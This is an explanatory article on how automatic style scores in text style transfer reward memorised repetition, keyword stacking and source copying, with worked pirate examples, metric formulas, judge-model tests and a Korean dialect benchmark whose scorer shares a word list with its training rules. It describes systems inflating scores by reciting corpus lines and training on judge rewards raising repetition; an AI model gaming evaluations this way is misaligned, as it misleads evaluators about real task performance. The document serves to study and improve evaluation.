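# How style scores reward memorised repetition in text-generation benchmarks, and how combined metrics respond

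## Style scores and the problem of repeated expressions

In text style transfer, a program rewrites a sentence, usually a neutral one, in a target style while keeping its meaning. The style may be a level of formality, a regional dialect, the English of Shakespeare's plays or the speech of a fictional character. In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) strictly require the output to be a paraphrase of the input. They distinguish this task from attribute transfer, which changes what the sentence asserts, for example by turning a negative restaurant review into a positive one. Much of the literature uses one name for both tasks, and both raise the same measurement problem.

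Researchers commonly use an automatic measure, the style score, to rate how strongly an output shows the target style. A program can raise this score by repeating expressions from its training texts, without rewriting anything.

Those texts form the target-style corpus, the real or synthetic writing from which a system learns the style. Pairs of sentences with the same content in two styles are scarce, so the corpus typically contains examples of the style but none of converting text into it.

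### Four outputs for one sentence

Suppose that the target style is a pirate's speech and the input is "The meeting has been moved to Friday". The target-style corpus contains, among other lines, "Arr, ye scurvy dogs, hoist the sails!" Four invented systems return the following:

- Output 1: "The meeting be moved to Friday, so it is"
- Output 2: "Arr, ye scurvy dogs, hoist the sails!"
- Output 3: "Arr, matey, the treasure meeting sails on Friday, ye scurvy dogs!"
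- Output 4: "The meeting has been moved to Friday. Arr, ye scurvy dogs!"

Only Output 1 is a faithful rewrite. Output 2 is the training line itself and contains nothing about a meeting. Output 3 keeps the meeting and the Friday but adds a treasure that is not in the input and omits the fact that the date has changed. Output 4 gives the whole message in office English, then adds a pirate's cry. This could be called a lazy attempt or no attempt, but the wording of the message is unchanged. Output 1 also looks the least piratical of the four, since it has no "Arr" or "matey", only an altered verb and a tag at the end.

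### Three properties, mostly scored by machine

Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* that researchers traditionally judge such outputs on style, preservation of content, and fluency. The style score often comes from a classifier, a program trained to recognise the style, and it measures nothing else about the text. An automatic meaning score measures how much of the input's content the output keeps. Evaluators compute it by comparing the output with the input or with a human-written reference, either word by word or through embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text. They often measure fluency by perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a language model.

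Human judgement remains the standard, but Mukherjee and colleagues point out that it is expensive, slow and hard to reproduce at scale. Krishna and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge meaning and fluency but left style to a classifier, because untrained workers who do not know the target styles have trouble telling them apart. Jeju dialect or the style of a particular Amazon reviewer is harder to recognise than pirate speech.

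Evaluation therefore relies heavily on automatic scores. In *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2023) reviewed 89 papers from leading venues. Every paper used at least one automatic metric, and 21 used nothing else. Automatic scores covered style in 77 papers, content in 66 and fluency in only 45. Human evaluation filled some of these gaps, but only one of the 68 papers that used it described it adequately.

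### How a style score rises while the task goes undone

Output 2 is real pirate speech, so even a flawless style scorer should give it a high mark, and improving the scorer will not remove the problem. The mistake is to treat a high style score as evidence that the system performed the rewrite. Krishna and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system for Shakespearean English could answer every input with "Wherefore art thou Romeo?" and score well on both style and fluency.

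*Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2018) includes a baseline called RetrieveOnly, which searches the target-style corpus for a sentence whose content resembles the input and returns it word for word. On sentences from Yelp reviews, where the task was to reverse the sentiment, human raters gave its outputs 4.2 out of 5 for the target attribute and 4.2 for grammar, the highest scores among the seven systems compared, but 2.7 for content, the lowest. Because people gave these scores, crude software cannot explain them, and they suggest that a stored sentence is very hard to beat when only the attribute counts.

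Systems that were not designed as baselines show a similar gap. Krishna and colleagues tested two systems that were then state of the art at converting between formal and informal English. A classifier assigned about 78 per cent of their outputs to the target style, while human judges accepted fewer than a quarter as paraphrases of the inputs. These figures do not distinguish reciting the corpus from the many other ways a system can lose meaning.

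Gupta and Ishihara's more recent *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tested six large language models on imitating 100 Amazon reviewers rather than rewriting given sentences. Each prompt included sample text by the reviewer, and each output was scored by its distance from that sample in an embedding built to capture writing style. Most models did poorly, and Gemini 3 Pro appeared to be the best mimic. But an overlap analysis showed that it had copied the most, taking sentences and phrases extensively from the samples, far beyond the level of reuse among human authors.

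Some evaluation procedures encourage copying. In *SeenRef*, Jung and An (2026) examined three published protocols in which a system receives a few texts by one person and must write like that person. As far as the protocols' papers specify, all three compare the output with the same texts the system received, and in one of them a system could earn the maximum score by returning one of those texts.

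Their own experiment, however, suggests that copying does not explain every inflated score. They trained adapters, small add-on modules for a language model, each on up to eight comments by one Korean Wikipedia user, and had each adapter write a further comment from a list of its main points. The outputs appeared closer to the author's style when compared with a text from the adapter's training set than when compared with an unseen text by the same author. Yet an adapter that reproduced its training texts in only 1.7 per cent of cases, when prompted with the matching points, showed the same estimated inflation as one that did so in 95.5 per cent. The test outputs almost never shared a long verbatim passage with the comparison text, so a search for copied passages would have flagged almost none of them. A suspiciously high style score is therefore a reason to look for repetition, but far from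 proof of it.

### Repetition, stacking and copying

The pirate outputs fail in different ways, and the names for these failures all depend on the idea of a style marker. A style marker is a word, phrase, ending or punctuation habit that is much more frequent in the target style than elsewhere. "Arr", "matey" and "ye" are pirate markers, as is "be" where standard English has "is". Li and colleagues called these "attribute markers". They observed that changing a few of them is often enough to change the attribute of a whole sentence, and built their systems on this.

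Memorised repetition is output that reproduces expressions from the training data instead of forming new ones in the style. Output 2 consists entirely of such repetition. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, distinguish verbatim memorisation, which reproduces training text word for word, from approximate memorisation, which stays close to a training text in content, structure or phrasing. To detect the approximate kind, researchers count the edits needed to turn one string into the other, divide by length and set a threshold. The distinction matters for scoring because a search for exact copies would miss an output that swapped "sails" for "anchor" in the training line, even though that output would still not mention Friday.

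"Training data" must be read broadly here, because the reviews that Gemini 3 Pro copied were in its prompt and it did not need to memorise them. The effect on a style score is the same whether the expressions come from the prompt or from the model's parameters.

It is harder to say where repetition begins. A pirate imitation that uses "ye" shares the word with the corpus, but nobody would call that copying, because such words are part of the pirate style. Sharing a whole sentence clearly is copying. "Ye scurvy dogs", which appears in both Output 3 and Output 4, is somewhere between the two, and no definition determines whether it counts. Gupta and Ishihara's comparison with human authors is a sensible way to handle this, since it measures the system's reuse against that of ordinary writers.

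Keyword stacking means filling an output with style markers whether or not they fit its content, as in Output 3. A score that counts markers rises with each one. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, describes a marker count for Korean dialects as a "lexical dialect-signal metric" and denies that it measures quality. Some evidence suggests that human readers judge dialect by other qualities. *DiaLLM* (2026) describes language models adapted to varieties of English, some of them trained with a reward for a high density of dialect features. Annotators judged a more natural output, with more contractions, to be more dialectal than the output of the model trained to maximise that reward. The two outputs did not clearly differ in measured feature density, so the finding suggests that naturalness adds to the impression of dialect but does not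 establish that extra markers weaken it.

Source copying means returning the input unchanged or nearly unchanged. It earns a high meaning score because it preserves the input's meaning. On the formality task, Krishna and colleagues tested a program that copies its input. It scored 80.1 out of 100 for meaning and 88.4 for fluency, but 5.2 for style. When the source and target varieties are closely related, copying can even appear to succeed at the whole task. *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* (2025) cites an earlier study of translation from standard Korean into the Jeju dialect, in which a trivial copying program scored high on BLEU, which counts the word sequences an output shares with a reference translation. Output 4 is source copying with a fragment of memorised repetition attached. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*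 (Zhu, 2026) includes examples of both source copying and keyword stacking in real outputs.

### Contamination and looping are different faults

Memorised repetition is easy to confuse with test-set contamination, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) define in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* as the presence of benchmark items in a model's pretraining data. They trained small language models on corpora containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test set of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Scores rose with the number of copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell to the level of models trained without the test set.

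A contaminated model has stored correct answers to the test questions. A system that returns Output 2 need not have had the sentence about the meeting in its training data, and its stored line doesn't answer that sentence. Rewording the test items therefore exposes contamination, and keeping them secret prevents it, but neither step detects or prevents memorised repetition. If the meeting were moved to Tuesday, the line about hoisting the sails would match the pirate style just as well.

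Looping is repetition within a single output. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied looping in models that write long chains of reasoning. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) appeared at least 20 times. One small model looped in 30 per cent of its responses when it always chose the most probable next token. A program can detect looping from the output alone, even if the looped phrases occur nowhere in the training data. Output 2 contains no word twice, so a program can detect its repetition only by comparing it with the corpus.

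Repetition across outputs is also worth checking, since it shows when a system answers every input with the same line. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) includes such a measure, the overlap among all the texts a system generates for one author.

### Gates and overlap penalties

Evaluators can combine the separate scores into one number, for instance by multiplying them, and they can add rules aimed at particular faults. One such rule, called a gate, removes or cuts credit when another score falls below a threshold. For example, a gate might give no credit for style to any output whose meaning score is too low. This gate is meant for outputs like Output 2, not Output 4, which contains the entire message.

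An overlap penalty lowers a score as the output becomes more similar to the training data. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* measures this similarity but reports it alongside the style score instead of deducting it. It compares each output with the target author's training corpus using BLEU-4, which measures overlap in sequences of up to four words. A high BLEU score is desirable in translation, but here it may mean that the system is reproducing its training texts. Deducting the overlap requires access to those texts. The penalty also has to leave room for style markers, because an output in the style of a pirate would normally share some expressions with the pirate corpus.

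## How style scores are computed and why repetition raises them

An automatic style score may come from a count of style markers, a trained classifier, a comparison of embeddings, or a language model acting as a judge. Each method needs a reference for the target style, which researchers usually draw from the target-style corpus or from other writing by the same person or character. A line repeated from the corpus matches the reference well because the line helped form that reference. The gain from repeating such a line varies by method.

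### Marker counts

A marker count needs only the output and a list of style markers. To compile the list, a researcher can rank words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares a word's frequency in the style with its frequency in a wider collection:

PMI = log₂ (P(word in style) / P(word overall))

A word that is twice as frequent in the style as overall has a PMI of 1, and a word eight times as frequent has a PMI of 3.

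Zhu, who needed keyword lists for fictional characters in Chinese dialogue, points out that PMI cannot rank words that occur in only one character's corpus. For such a word, the ratio depends only on that corpus's share of the whole collection. With five corpora of equal size, every exclusive word has a PMI of log₂ 5, or about 2.3, whether the character uses it once or a hundred times. Zhu therefore multiplies PMI by a term that grows slowly with the number of uses in the style, and calls the result TF-PMI:

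weight = (1 + ln count) × log₂ (P(word in style) / P(word overall))

Suppose the pirate corpus has 1,000 words and the whole collection has 10,000. A catchphrase, treated here as one word, occurs 20 times in the pirate corpus and nowhere else. Its rate is 0.02 in the pirate corpus and 0.002 overall, so its weight is (1 + ln 20) × log₂ 10, or about 13.3. A function word occurs 40 times in the pirate corpus, so its rate is 0.04 there, and its overall rate is 0.02. Its weight is (1 + ln 40) × log₂ 2, or about 4.7. The catchphrase is half as frequent but weighs nearly three times as much. A word that occurs only once, in the pirate corpus, weighs 3.3. The heaviest markers are therefore expressions that are repeated in the pirate corpus and absent from the others, and a model trained on the pirate corpus is repeatedly exposed to them.

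Before ranking, Zhu removes punctuation and stop words, which are very common words that text-processing programs often discard. Zhu also drops words that make up more than 10 per cent of the whole collection or less than 0.01 per cent of the style. An English stop list would probably remove "be", "so", "it" and "is", the four words that account for all the pirate style in Output 1.

The ranking also reflects topic. Zhu's top words for a character called Ayaka include the Chinese for "tea ceremony", "festival" and "swordsmanship", and those for a corpus of psychological counselling include "anxiety" and "pressure". These words are frequent because of what the speakers talk about. Zhu uses the lists to guide a rewriting system, and scoring that system with the same lists would raise a further problem, because it would be scored on the words it was guided to use.

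With a list in hand, the simplest score is marker density, the number of markers divided by the number of words. Zhu computes a version of it, particles and interjections divided by all tokens, as one feature of a character's speech. For the four pirate outputs, the list "arr, matey, ye, scurvy, treasure, sails" gives these values:

| Output | Markers | Words | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The meeting be moved to Friday, so it is" | 0 | 9 | 0 |
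| 2. "Arr, ye scurvy dogs, hoist the sails!" | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
| 3. "Arr, matey, the treasure meeting sails on Friday, ye scurvy dogs!" | 6 | 11 | 0.55 |
| 4. "The meeting has been moved to Friday. Arr, ye scurvy dogs!" | 3 | 11 | 0.27 |

The faithful rewrite scores zero and the recited training line scores highest. Adding "be" to the list would raise Output 1 to 0.11, which is still the lowest score. Density doesn't depend on the input, word order or meaning. "Sails" counts equally as a noun in Output 2 and as a verb in Output 3, and the single word "Arr!" would score a perfect 1. The method also doesn't suit a restrained style. On Zhu's normalised scale, the playful character Hutao has a marker density of 1.000 and the solemn Zhongli has 0.000, so even a perfect imitation of Zhongli would have a density score near zero.

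In *StyleM*, Li and Harrison (2022) had earlier built a related score for image captions written in a given mood or personality. Their contrastive n-gram score covers sequences of one to four words. For each sequence, they count the sentences in one style's data that contain it, and convert the count into a rank between 0 and 1 among all sequences of the same length. They subtract the sequence's rank in each other style from its rank in the first, add up the differences, and divide the sum by the total number of styles and again by the number of styles in which the sequence occurs. A sequence scores highest if it is in every sentence of one style and in no sentence of any other. A caption's overall score, called OnlyStyle, is the average score of its sequences.

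The second division suppresses ordinary words such as "the" without a stop list. It also favours any sentence that occurs in only one style's data, whatever the sentence is about. Li and Harrison found this effect when they collected 96 responses from crowdworkers, who ranked three generated captions for each of six moods. OnlyStyle produced the same ranking as the crowdworkers for three moods and swapped one pair for each of the other three. For "Happy", it ranked "i love rugby" above "what a beautiful day", which people had preferred. The rugby caption occurs as a complete sentence only in the "Happy" data, while the other phrase also occurs under "Warm", "Cheerful" and "Enthusiastic". For "Curious", OnlyStyle ranked a sentence about counting lamps above one about what some people were thinking, and again only the higher-ranked sentence was in the "Curious" data.

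In all three disagreements, the metric favoured a generated caption that already existed in the dataset under the target label and no other. Eighteen captions are a very small sample, but the formula predicts this result. OnlyStyle did much better on human-written captions. In a dataset with 215 styles, about 98 per cent of them scored higher under their own style than under another. But the n-gram scores came from the same dataset, so some of that success may come from matching the captions themselves.

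### Classifiers and distance to a centroid

A style classifier returns the probability that a text belongs to the target style. Researchers train it on labelled examples, usually the target-style corpus and a contrasting one, and report the share of outputs it assigns to the target. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) calls this share "transfer strength". According to *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019), early work on style transfer had no other automatic measure. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 23 papers and found that 14 used a neural network with a single convolutional layer, which responds mainly to short sequences of words. They used a much larger model, RoBERTa-large, instead and report significantly more reliable results.

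A very simple invented classifier starts from log-odds of −2, which presumes that a text is not pirate speech, and adds 2 for every marker on the list above. Output 1 gets a probability of 0.12, Output 4 gets 0.98, and Outputs 2 and 3 get more than 0.99. With the usual threshold of 0.5, only Output 1, the faithful rewrite, fails. Output 4 has half the marker density of Output 2 but still passes easily, because plain words do not lower the score. A real classifier learns subtler cues and might well recognise "be moved" and "so it is". But *Style Transfer in Text* warned in 2017 that a model can easily reach a transfer strength of 100 per cent by generating only words of the target style.

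The classifier never receives the input sentence, so losing its meaning cannot lower an output's score, though keeping it sometimes can. *Monolingual and Cross-lingual Zero-shot Style Transfer* (2018) used a classifier trained on corpora that included European Parliament speeches and film subtitles, and notes that it was really a domain classifier, which relied on content as well as style. A rewritten parliamentary sentence is still about parliamentary business, which counts against it when the target is subtitles. A subtitle repeated from memory has the right topic as well as the right style, so it could score higher than a perfect rewrite. The paper attributes its low scores to topic, although its system raised the share of outputs assigned to the target by up to three times.

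*Style or Content?* (2026) proposes a way to measure this dependence on content. The researchers freeze a trained style classifier, take its internal representation of a passage in one style, and test whether a linear mapping is enough to find the same passage in another style. If it is, the representation still contains information about what the passage says, and the classifier's final output may depend on that information.

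A memorised line also raises the score more directly when the classifier and the system learn from the same corpus, because the classifier has been trained to label that exact line correctly. Using several classifiers only partly helps. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* averages six authorship classifiers to reduce the bias of any one, but four of them use the paper's own method and may share its weaknesses. Even six independent classifiers would probably, and correctly, attribute a copied passage to its author.

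A centroid gives a graded style score. Zhu trained a Chinese version of RoBERTa to tell eight characters apart, using the same stylised lines used to train the rewriting system. The model turns each line into a list of 256 numbers. For each character, Zhu averaged the lists for 80 per cent of the lines. This average is the centroid, and it stays fixed. An output's style score is the cosine similarity between its list and the centroid, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction and has a maximum of 1.

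Some algebra shows when a copied line gains from this. Suppose that every embedding has length 1, that the corpus has n lines, and that the average similarity between two different lines is s. The average similarity between a corpus line and the centroid is then √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)s). For a new line by the same character, whose average similarity to the corpus lines is also s, the value is s divided by that same square root. With s = 0.6 the results are:

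| Lines in the corpus | Copied line | New authentic line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

A copied line scores higher partly because it is one of the lines averaged into the character's centroid, though this effect almost vanishes in a large corpus. Copying also helps because a rewriting system rarely produces lines as authentic as the character's own, and a copied line gets the score of authentic text without any imitation. The embedding may raise the score further, since it was trained to separate the characters using these same lines and may place them closer to the character's centroid than new lines by the same character.

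Zhu acknowledges that the score "may partly reward proximity to the training corpus" but gives several reasons to think the effect is limited. The rewriting system was not trained on the style score, and the test sentences came from independent sources. The character with the most data also did not do best, since MuICE, with 2,026 training pairs, ranked below Hutao, with 737, on the paper's combined score. The first two points make deliberate exploitation unlikely, but a system can still return a stock line for any test sentence. The comparison of corpus sizes is weak evidence, because size hardly affects the algebra above once a corpus has a few hundred lines. A better check would use the 20 per cent of lines that Zhu kept out of the centroids. If those lines scored clearly lower than the training lines, the difference would measure how much the score favours text already included in the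 centroids.

### General style embeddings

Evaluators can use an embedding pretrained on text by many writers instead of training a model on the target-style corpus. They compare the embedding of the output with that of a sample of the target author's text, usually by cosine similarity. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) uses three such embeddings. LUAR is optimised for authorship verification, which means deciding whether one person wrote two texts. StyleCAV is trained to separate style from topic, and StyleDistance is trained on synthetic pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning but different styles.

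For each embedding, the paper reports a "Towards" score, which measures similarity to the target sample, and an "Away" score, which measures divergence from the source text. An unchanged copy of the source gets a low "Away" score. Output 2 would score well on both, since it is the target's own text and shares nothing with the source sentence about the meeting. The paper therefore checks separately for wording copied from the sample.

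These embeddings are not learned from the target corpus, but the comparison can still favour repetition. If the sample is a single text, a system that reproduces it gets a similarity of 1, as in the first row of the table above, while a new text by the real author would score lower. Jung and An found this loophole in one published protocol.

The writing prompt can also give the model some of the author's wording. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), a language model wrote 1,000 posts imitating 50 bloggers. The prompts summarised real posts in neutral language, because using a post's first sentence as the prompt had inflated baseline scores by 28 percentage points. A real first sentence gives the model both words to repeat and a style to continue, and the 28-point figure does not show how much each contributed.

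Even with neutral prompts, all four methods in that study had LUAR scores below the "cross-author human floor", which is the similarity between different human authors. By this measure, a post generated to imitate a particular blogger was less like that blogger's writing than a post by some other person. LUAR scores apparently reflect a general difference between machine-written and human-written text. A sentence copied from a human author would not be marked down for that difference, which may be a large part of why copying raises style scores.

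### Language models as judges

A judge model receives a prompt that describes the style, the output and often a scoring guide or reference answer. It returns a rating or a yes-or-no verdict. The instructions determine what it can penalise. For a warm, humorous style, *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) instructs the judge to rate only how well the style matches and to ignore factual correctness and task success. This is reasonable if another score measures meaning, but a judge that follows the instruction should give Output 2 full marks.

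A judge can also reward recognisable markers without being instructed to ignore content. It learns about characters from its training text, where catchphrases are easier to recognise than slight changes in grammar. Zhu notes that a judge may favour familiar characters, and describes one that gave the top persona score to an output full of markers and unrelated content.

Style pass rates depend on which model is the judge. *PersonaFactory* (2026) gave the same 100 rewrites to four judge models, and the share that passed on style ranged from 78 to 93 per cent. A reported pass rate of 85 per cent therefore means little unless the report names the judge.

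*APM* (2026) tests candidate judges for consistency. The researchers ask a judge to score how far a response follows a style principle and, separately, how far it avoids the same principle. The two scores should add up to about 11 on the benchmark's scale, and across many responses one should fall as the other rises. If a judge gives 9 for both, its scores reflect something else, perhaps general quality. The test would expose a judge that marks everything high, but not one that rewards catchphrases, because that judge would pass by giving Output 2 a high mark for pirate speech and a low mark for avoiding it.

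Training a model on a judge's ratings can make these weaknesses matter more. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a repetition score of 11.51 for a small language model, and 13.58 after training with rewards based on a scoring rubric. The paper attributes such increases to judges' insensitivity to repeated wording. Its own method, which uses pairwise comparisons and a graded sequence of training tasks, reduced the score to 7.52, so judge-based training does not always increase repetition. However, the score does not cover memorised repetition, which a judge that has never seen the corpus is even less likely to notice.

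### How well the scores identify style

In meta-evaluation, researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with a more trusted standard, such as human ratings or known authorship. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) used authorship as the standard and built 636 test items from eight collections, including news, emails, song lyrics and short stories. Each item has a reference text and two candidates, and the metric must pick the candidate closer in style to the reference.

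In the easiest setting, one candidate is by the reference author and the other is by a different author in a different kind of writing. In the middle setting, both candidates are the same kind of writing. In the hardest, one language model writes both candidates in answer to the same request, once with a sample of the author's text in its prompt and once without. Random choice is right 50 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for some of the scores that Jangra and colleagues tested:

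| Score | Different kind of writing | Same kind, different author | Same model, with or without a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 86.9 | 70.0 | 63.1 |
| StyleDistance | 92.6 | 66.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96.1 | 80.7 | 67.8 |
| Best ensemble | 96.7 | 80.2 | 69.3 |

Style embeddings lost 38.3 per cent of their accuracy between the easiest and the hardest setting, compared with 26.7 per cent for measures of shared wording and 11.3 per cent for judges. With StyleDistance, the average gap between the two candidates' similarities to the reference shrank from 0.19 to 0.01. The hardest setting is the closest to practice, where an evaluator has to decide whether a model has moved towards an author's style at all.

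The figure for judges is misleading because it averages in small models that did worse than chance in the easiest setting and so had little room to fall. One of them rose from 15.7 to 41.8 per cent. Taken alone, GPT-4.1 fell by about 29 per cent, slightly more than BLEU. In the hardest setting, its lead over BLEU was not statistically significant.

BLEU's fairly good result is hard to interpret because the overlap it counts can also come from copying. Jangra and colleagues suggest that longer texts give BLEU more stylistic habits to detect. They also raise the possibility of contamination, because the collections are older than the generating model's training data and the model may have reproduced phrases from them. If so, BLEU's apparent sensitivity to style is partly sensitivity to memorised repetition, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

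Combining scores helped most when the components were weak. The best ensemble without a language model averaged 78.0 per cent across the three settings, compared with 73.3 for BLEU, its strongest member. The best ensemble overall combined BLEU, ROUGE-1 (a similar overlap measure), StyleDistance and GPT-4.1. It averaged 82.1 per cent, but GPT-4.1 alone averaged 81.5, and the difference was not significant in any setting. The researchers weighted the members by their performance on the same items used to test the ensembles, so these gains are an upper bound.

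Comparing judges with human ratings gives different results, which depend on the task. Mukherjee and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings of sentiment transfer and detoxification (removing abusive language) in English, Hindi and Bengali. Across the five combinations of task and language, GPT-4's correlation with the human style ratings was between 0.74 and 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement. A classifier's was between 0.36 and 0.61, and that of the small judge Llama 3.1 8B was between −0.17 and 0.20.

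In all five cases the classifier also did worse than Jensen–Shannon divergence, a statistical distance between the source text and the output. This distance shows only how far an output has moved from the source, not whether it has moved towards the target style, so it would be very large for a system that answered every input with a memorised line. It may have worked in this test because many poor outputs stayed close to the source.

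Judges do much worse on personal style. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026) tested 32 metrics on rewrites in ten languages. Nine language models rewrote source texts in the style of reference texts, mostly short stories from Reddit. The full dataset has 10,038 items with two rewrites each. Three people rated every rewrite on four scales. On the style scale, a higher rating is better. On the other three, a higher rating means more factual errors, more leakage (unnecessary content from the style reference) or lower usability.

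Verbatim overlap measures similarity, so it rises with copying. The embedding measures are distances, which fall as texts become more alike, so a negative correlation with style means that closer texts received better ratings. The paper describes the leakage metrics as comparing the output with the source text in one sentence and with the style reference in another, but only the second description fits the signs. The last column below gives a calibrated score, explained after the table. All figures come from Jangra and de Wynter.

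| Metric | Correlation with rated style | Correlation with rated leakage | Calibrated quality for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim overlap (similarity) | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| LaBSE, an embedding of meaning (distance) | 0.07 | −0.57 | 0.43 |
| StyleDistance (distance, English only) | −0.26 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judge | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
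| All available metrics combined | – | – | 0.78 |

Rewrites that shared more wording with the style reference got worse leakage ratings and practically no better style ratings. People who could rate both properties did not, on the whole, mistake borrowed content for style. Most rewrites leaked little, however, so the result is weaker evidence about systems that recite whole sentences. StyleDistance was weakly related to rated style in English and unrelated to leakage, so an evaluator could not have used it to detect borrowed content.

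GPT-5.5 was good at ranking rewrites by leakage but almost useless at ranking them by style. When one of two rewrites was clearly better, its agreement with people was 0.95 for leakage and 0.01 for style, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking a judge about leakage separately may therefore catch borrowed content even when its style ratings can't be trusted.

Raw correlations can hide a metric's usefulness, so Jangra and de Wynter also trained a statistical model to predict human ratings from each metric. They call the resulting quality Ψ:

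Ψ = (error of a constant guess − error of the metric) / (error of a constant guess − error of a human rater)

The constant guess is the average rating, and the human error is how far one rater is from the other two. A value of 0 means the metric adds nothing to the constant guess, and 1 means it predicts the ratings as well as a person does. On style, verbatim overlap and LaBSE rose from near-zero correlations to 0.43, ahead of every judge. An embedding called mStyleRepr reached 0.59 but covered only three of the ten languages.

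Verbatim overlap can help to predict style ratings without being a good style score or something a system should try to raise. The calibration determines separately for each language whether a high value predicts a better or a worse rating. LaBSE, for example, correlated positively with style ratings in most languages but strongly negatively in Frisian and Japanese, and the two effects cancelled out in the average. For verbatim overlap, Ψ ranged from 0 in English to 0.85 in Filipino.

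The combination of all available metrics reached 0.78 on style, nearly twice the best value for a single metric that covered all ten languages. No metric added much information that the others lacked, so the evidence for style seems to be spread across many measurements. The gain is larger than in the 2025 study, but learning the combination requires human ratings in each language. The rated rewrites mostly kept to the source, so the training data included few outputs that were recited or stuffed with markers, and the combination may not give such outputs lower scores.

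## When the scorer and the training data share a word list

A score that counts style markers may use the same word list that shaped the model's training data. Han's 2026 study of Korean dialects measures how much this overlap can inflate the score. Large collections of real Korean dialect speech exist, but their terms forbid redistribution, so researchers may publish a model trained on them but not the data itself. Synthetic dialect avoids this restriction. A rule-based program makes it by replacing words and endings in standard Korean sentences with dialect forms. Han wanted to know how much of the benefit of real data these synthetic sentences provide.

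### The benchmark and the recovery ratio

Han's benchmark, KoDialectBench, has 1,000 items from five regions: Gangwon, Gyeongsang, Jeolla, Chungcheong and Jeju. It tests whether a model can understand dialect, identify its region and write it. Han released the scoring code but replaced the sentences with coded identifiers, so users can rebuild the items from their own licensed copies.

In the writing task, the dialectness score counts markers, and the region match score depends on whether those markers belong to the requested region. A third score, chrF, counts the short character sequences an output shares with a human-written dialect sentence, and doesn't use the marker list.

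Han trained copies of one language model, Qwen3.8-27B, on real or synthetic dialect and compared them with the original, or base, model. The main result is a ratio called recovery:

recovery = (synthetic score − base score) / (real-data score − base score)

Recovery is 0 if synthetic training adds nothing and 100 per cent if it helps as much as real data. A recovery of 100 per cent does not mean perfect dialect, only that the synthetic model equals the real-data one. These are the results for the main synthetic model, which had 26,600 training examples:

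| Measure | Base | Synthetic | Real data | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (chrF) | 50.69 | 69.45 | 80.14 | 63.7% |
| Region identification (% correct) | 24.7 | 74.6 | 79.4 | 91.2% |
| Writing: dialectness | 0.0337 | 0.1329 | 0.1412 | 92.3% |
| Writing: region match | 0.1025 | 0.6879 | 0.5934 | 119.3% |
| Writing: chrF against human dialect | 45.19 | 58.97 | 64.21 | 72.4% |

The figure of 119.3 per cent is a warning sign because, taken literally, it means that synthetic Jeju or Jeolla sentences taught the model to match a region's speech better than real sentences from that region did. On chrF, the same outputs recovered only 72.4 per cent, and no model trained on synthetic data beat the one trained on real data.

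Part of the excess over 100 per cent may come from the amount of training data, since the real-data model had only 8,600 examples. Han's raw scores give a recovery of about 99 per cent on region match for a model trained on the same number of synthetic examples. This removes the excess, but recovery on region match is still far higher than the same model's 67.9 per cent on chrF.

Han also reports ADI2, the product of dialectness and region match. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) introduced this score for Arabic dialects. It multiplies the outputs of two trained models, one rating how dialectal a text is and the other estimating the probability that it belongs to the right country. In the Korean version, both factors depend on the marker list, so multiplying them does not correct for that dependence. Recovery for the product, calculated from the raw scores, is about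 105 per cent.

### The disjointness test

Han then checked whether the marker scores were independent of the rules that produced the training data. The test has three steps:

1. List every dialect form that the rules can produce, including all variants of words and endings.
2. Delete those forms from the list of markers used for scoring.
3. Score the models again with the markers that remain.

The third step was impossible because no markers remained in any of the five regions. For Jeju, the scoring list had 12,790 markers, and the rules could produce 13,913 forms, including all of those markers. For Chungcheong, the list had 1,991 markers, and the rules could produce 3,263 forms.

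Suppose a set of pirate rules changes "is" to "be", "my" to "me" and "friend" to "matey", and the scorer counts "be", "me" and "matey". A model trained on the output of these rules learns exactly the words the scorer counts, while a model trained on real pirate speech also learns words it ignores, such as "avast" and "belay". The list therefore favours the model trained on synthetic text, even though every word on the list is authentic.

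The Korean list has the same gap. When Han collected dialect forms from test sentences that were not used to make the list, the rules did not cover between 32.6 and 51.5 per cent of the forms, depending on the region. A real-data model could learn such forms from its training sentences, but using them would not raise its deployed scores.

Checking the quality of the rules would not reveal this problem. In *Multi-VALUE* (2022), which describes a similar rule-based system for English dialects, native speakers of ten dialects judged whether sentences were grammatical. Such judgements can show that a rule produces plausible dialect, but not how much of the dialect the rules leave out or whether a scorer has the same omissions.

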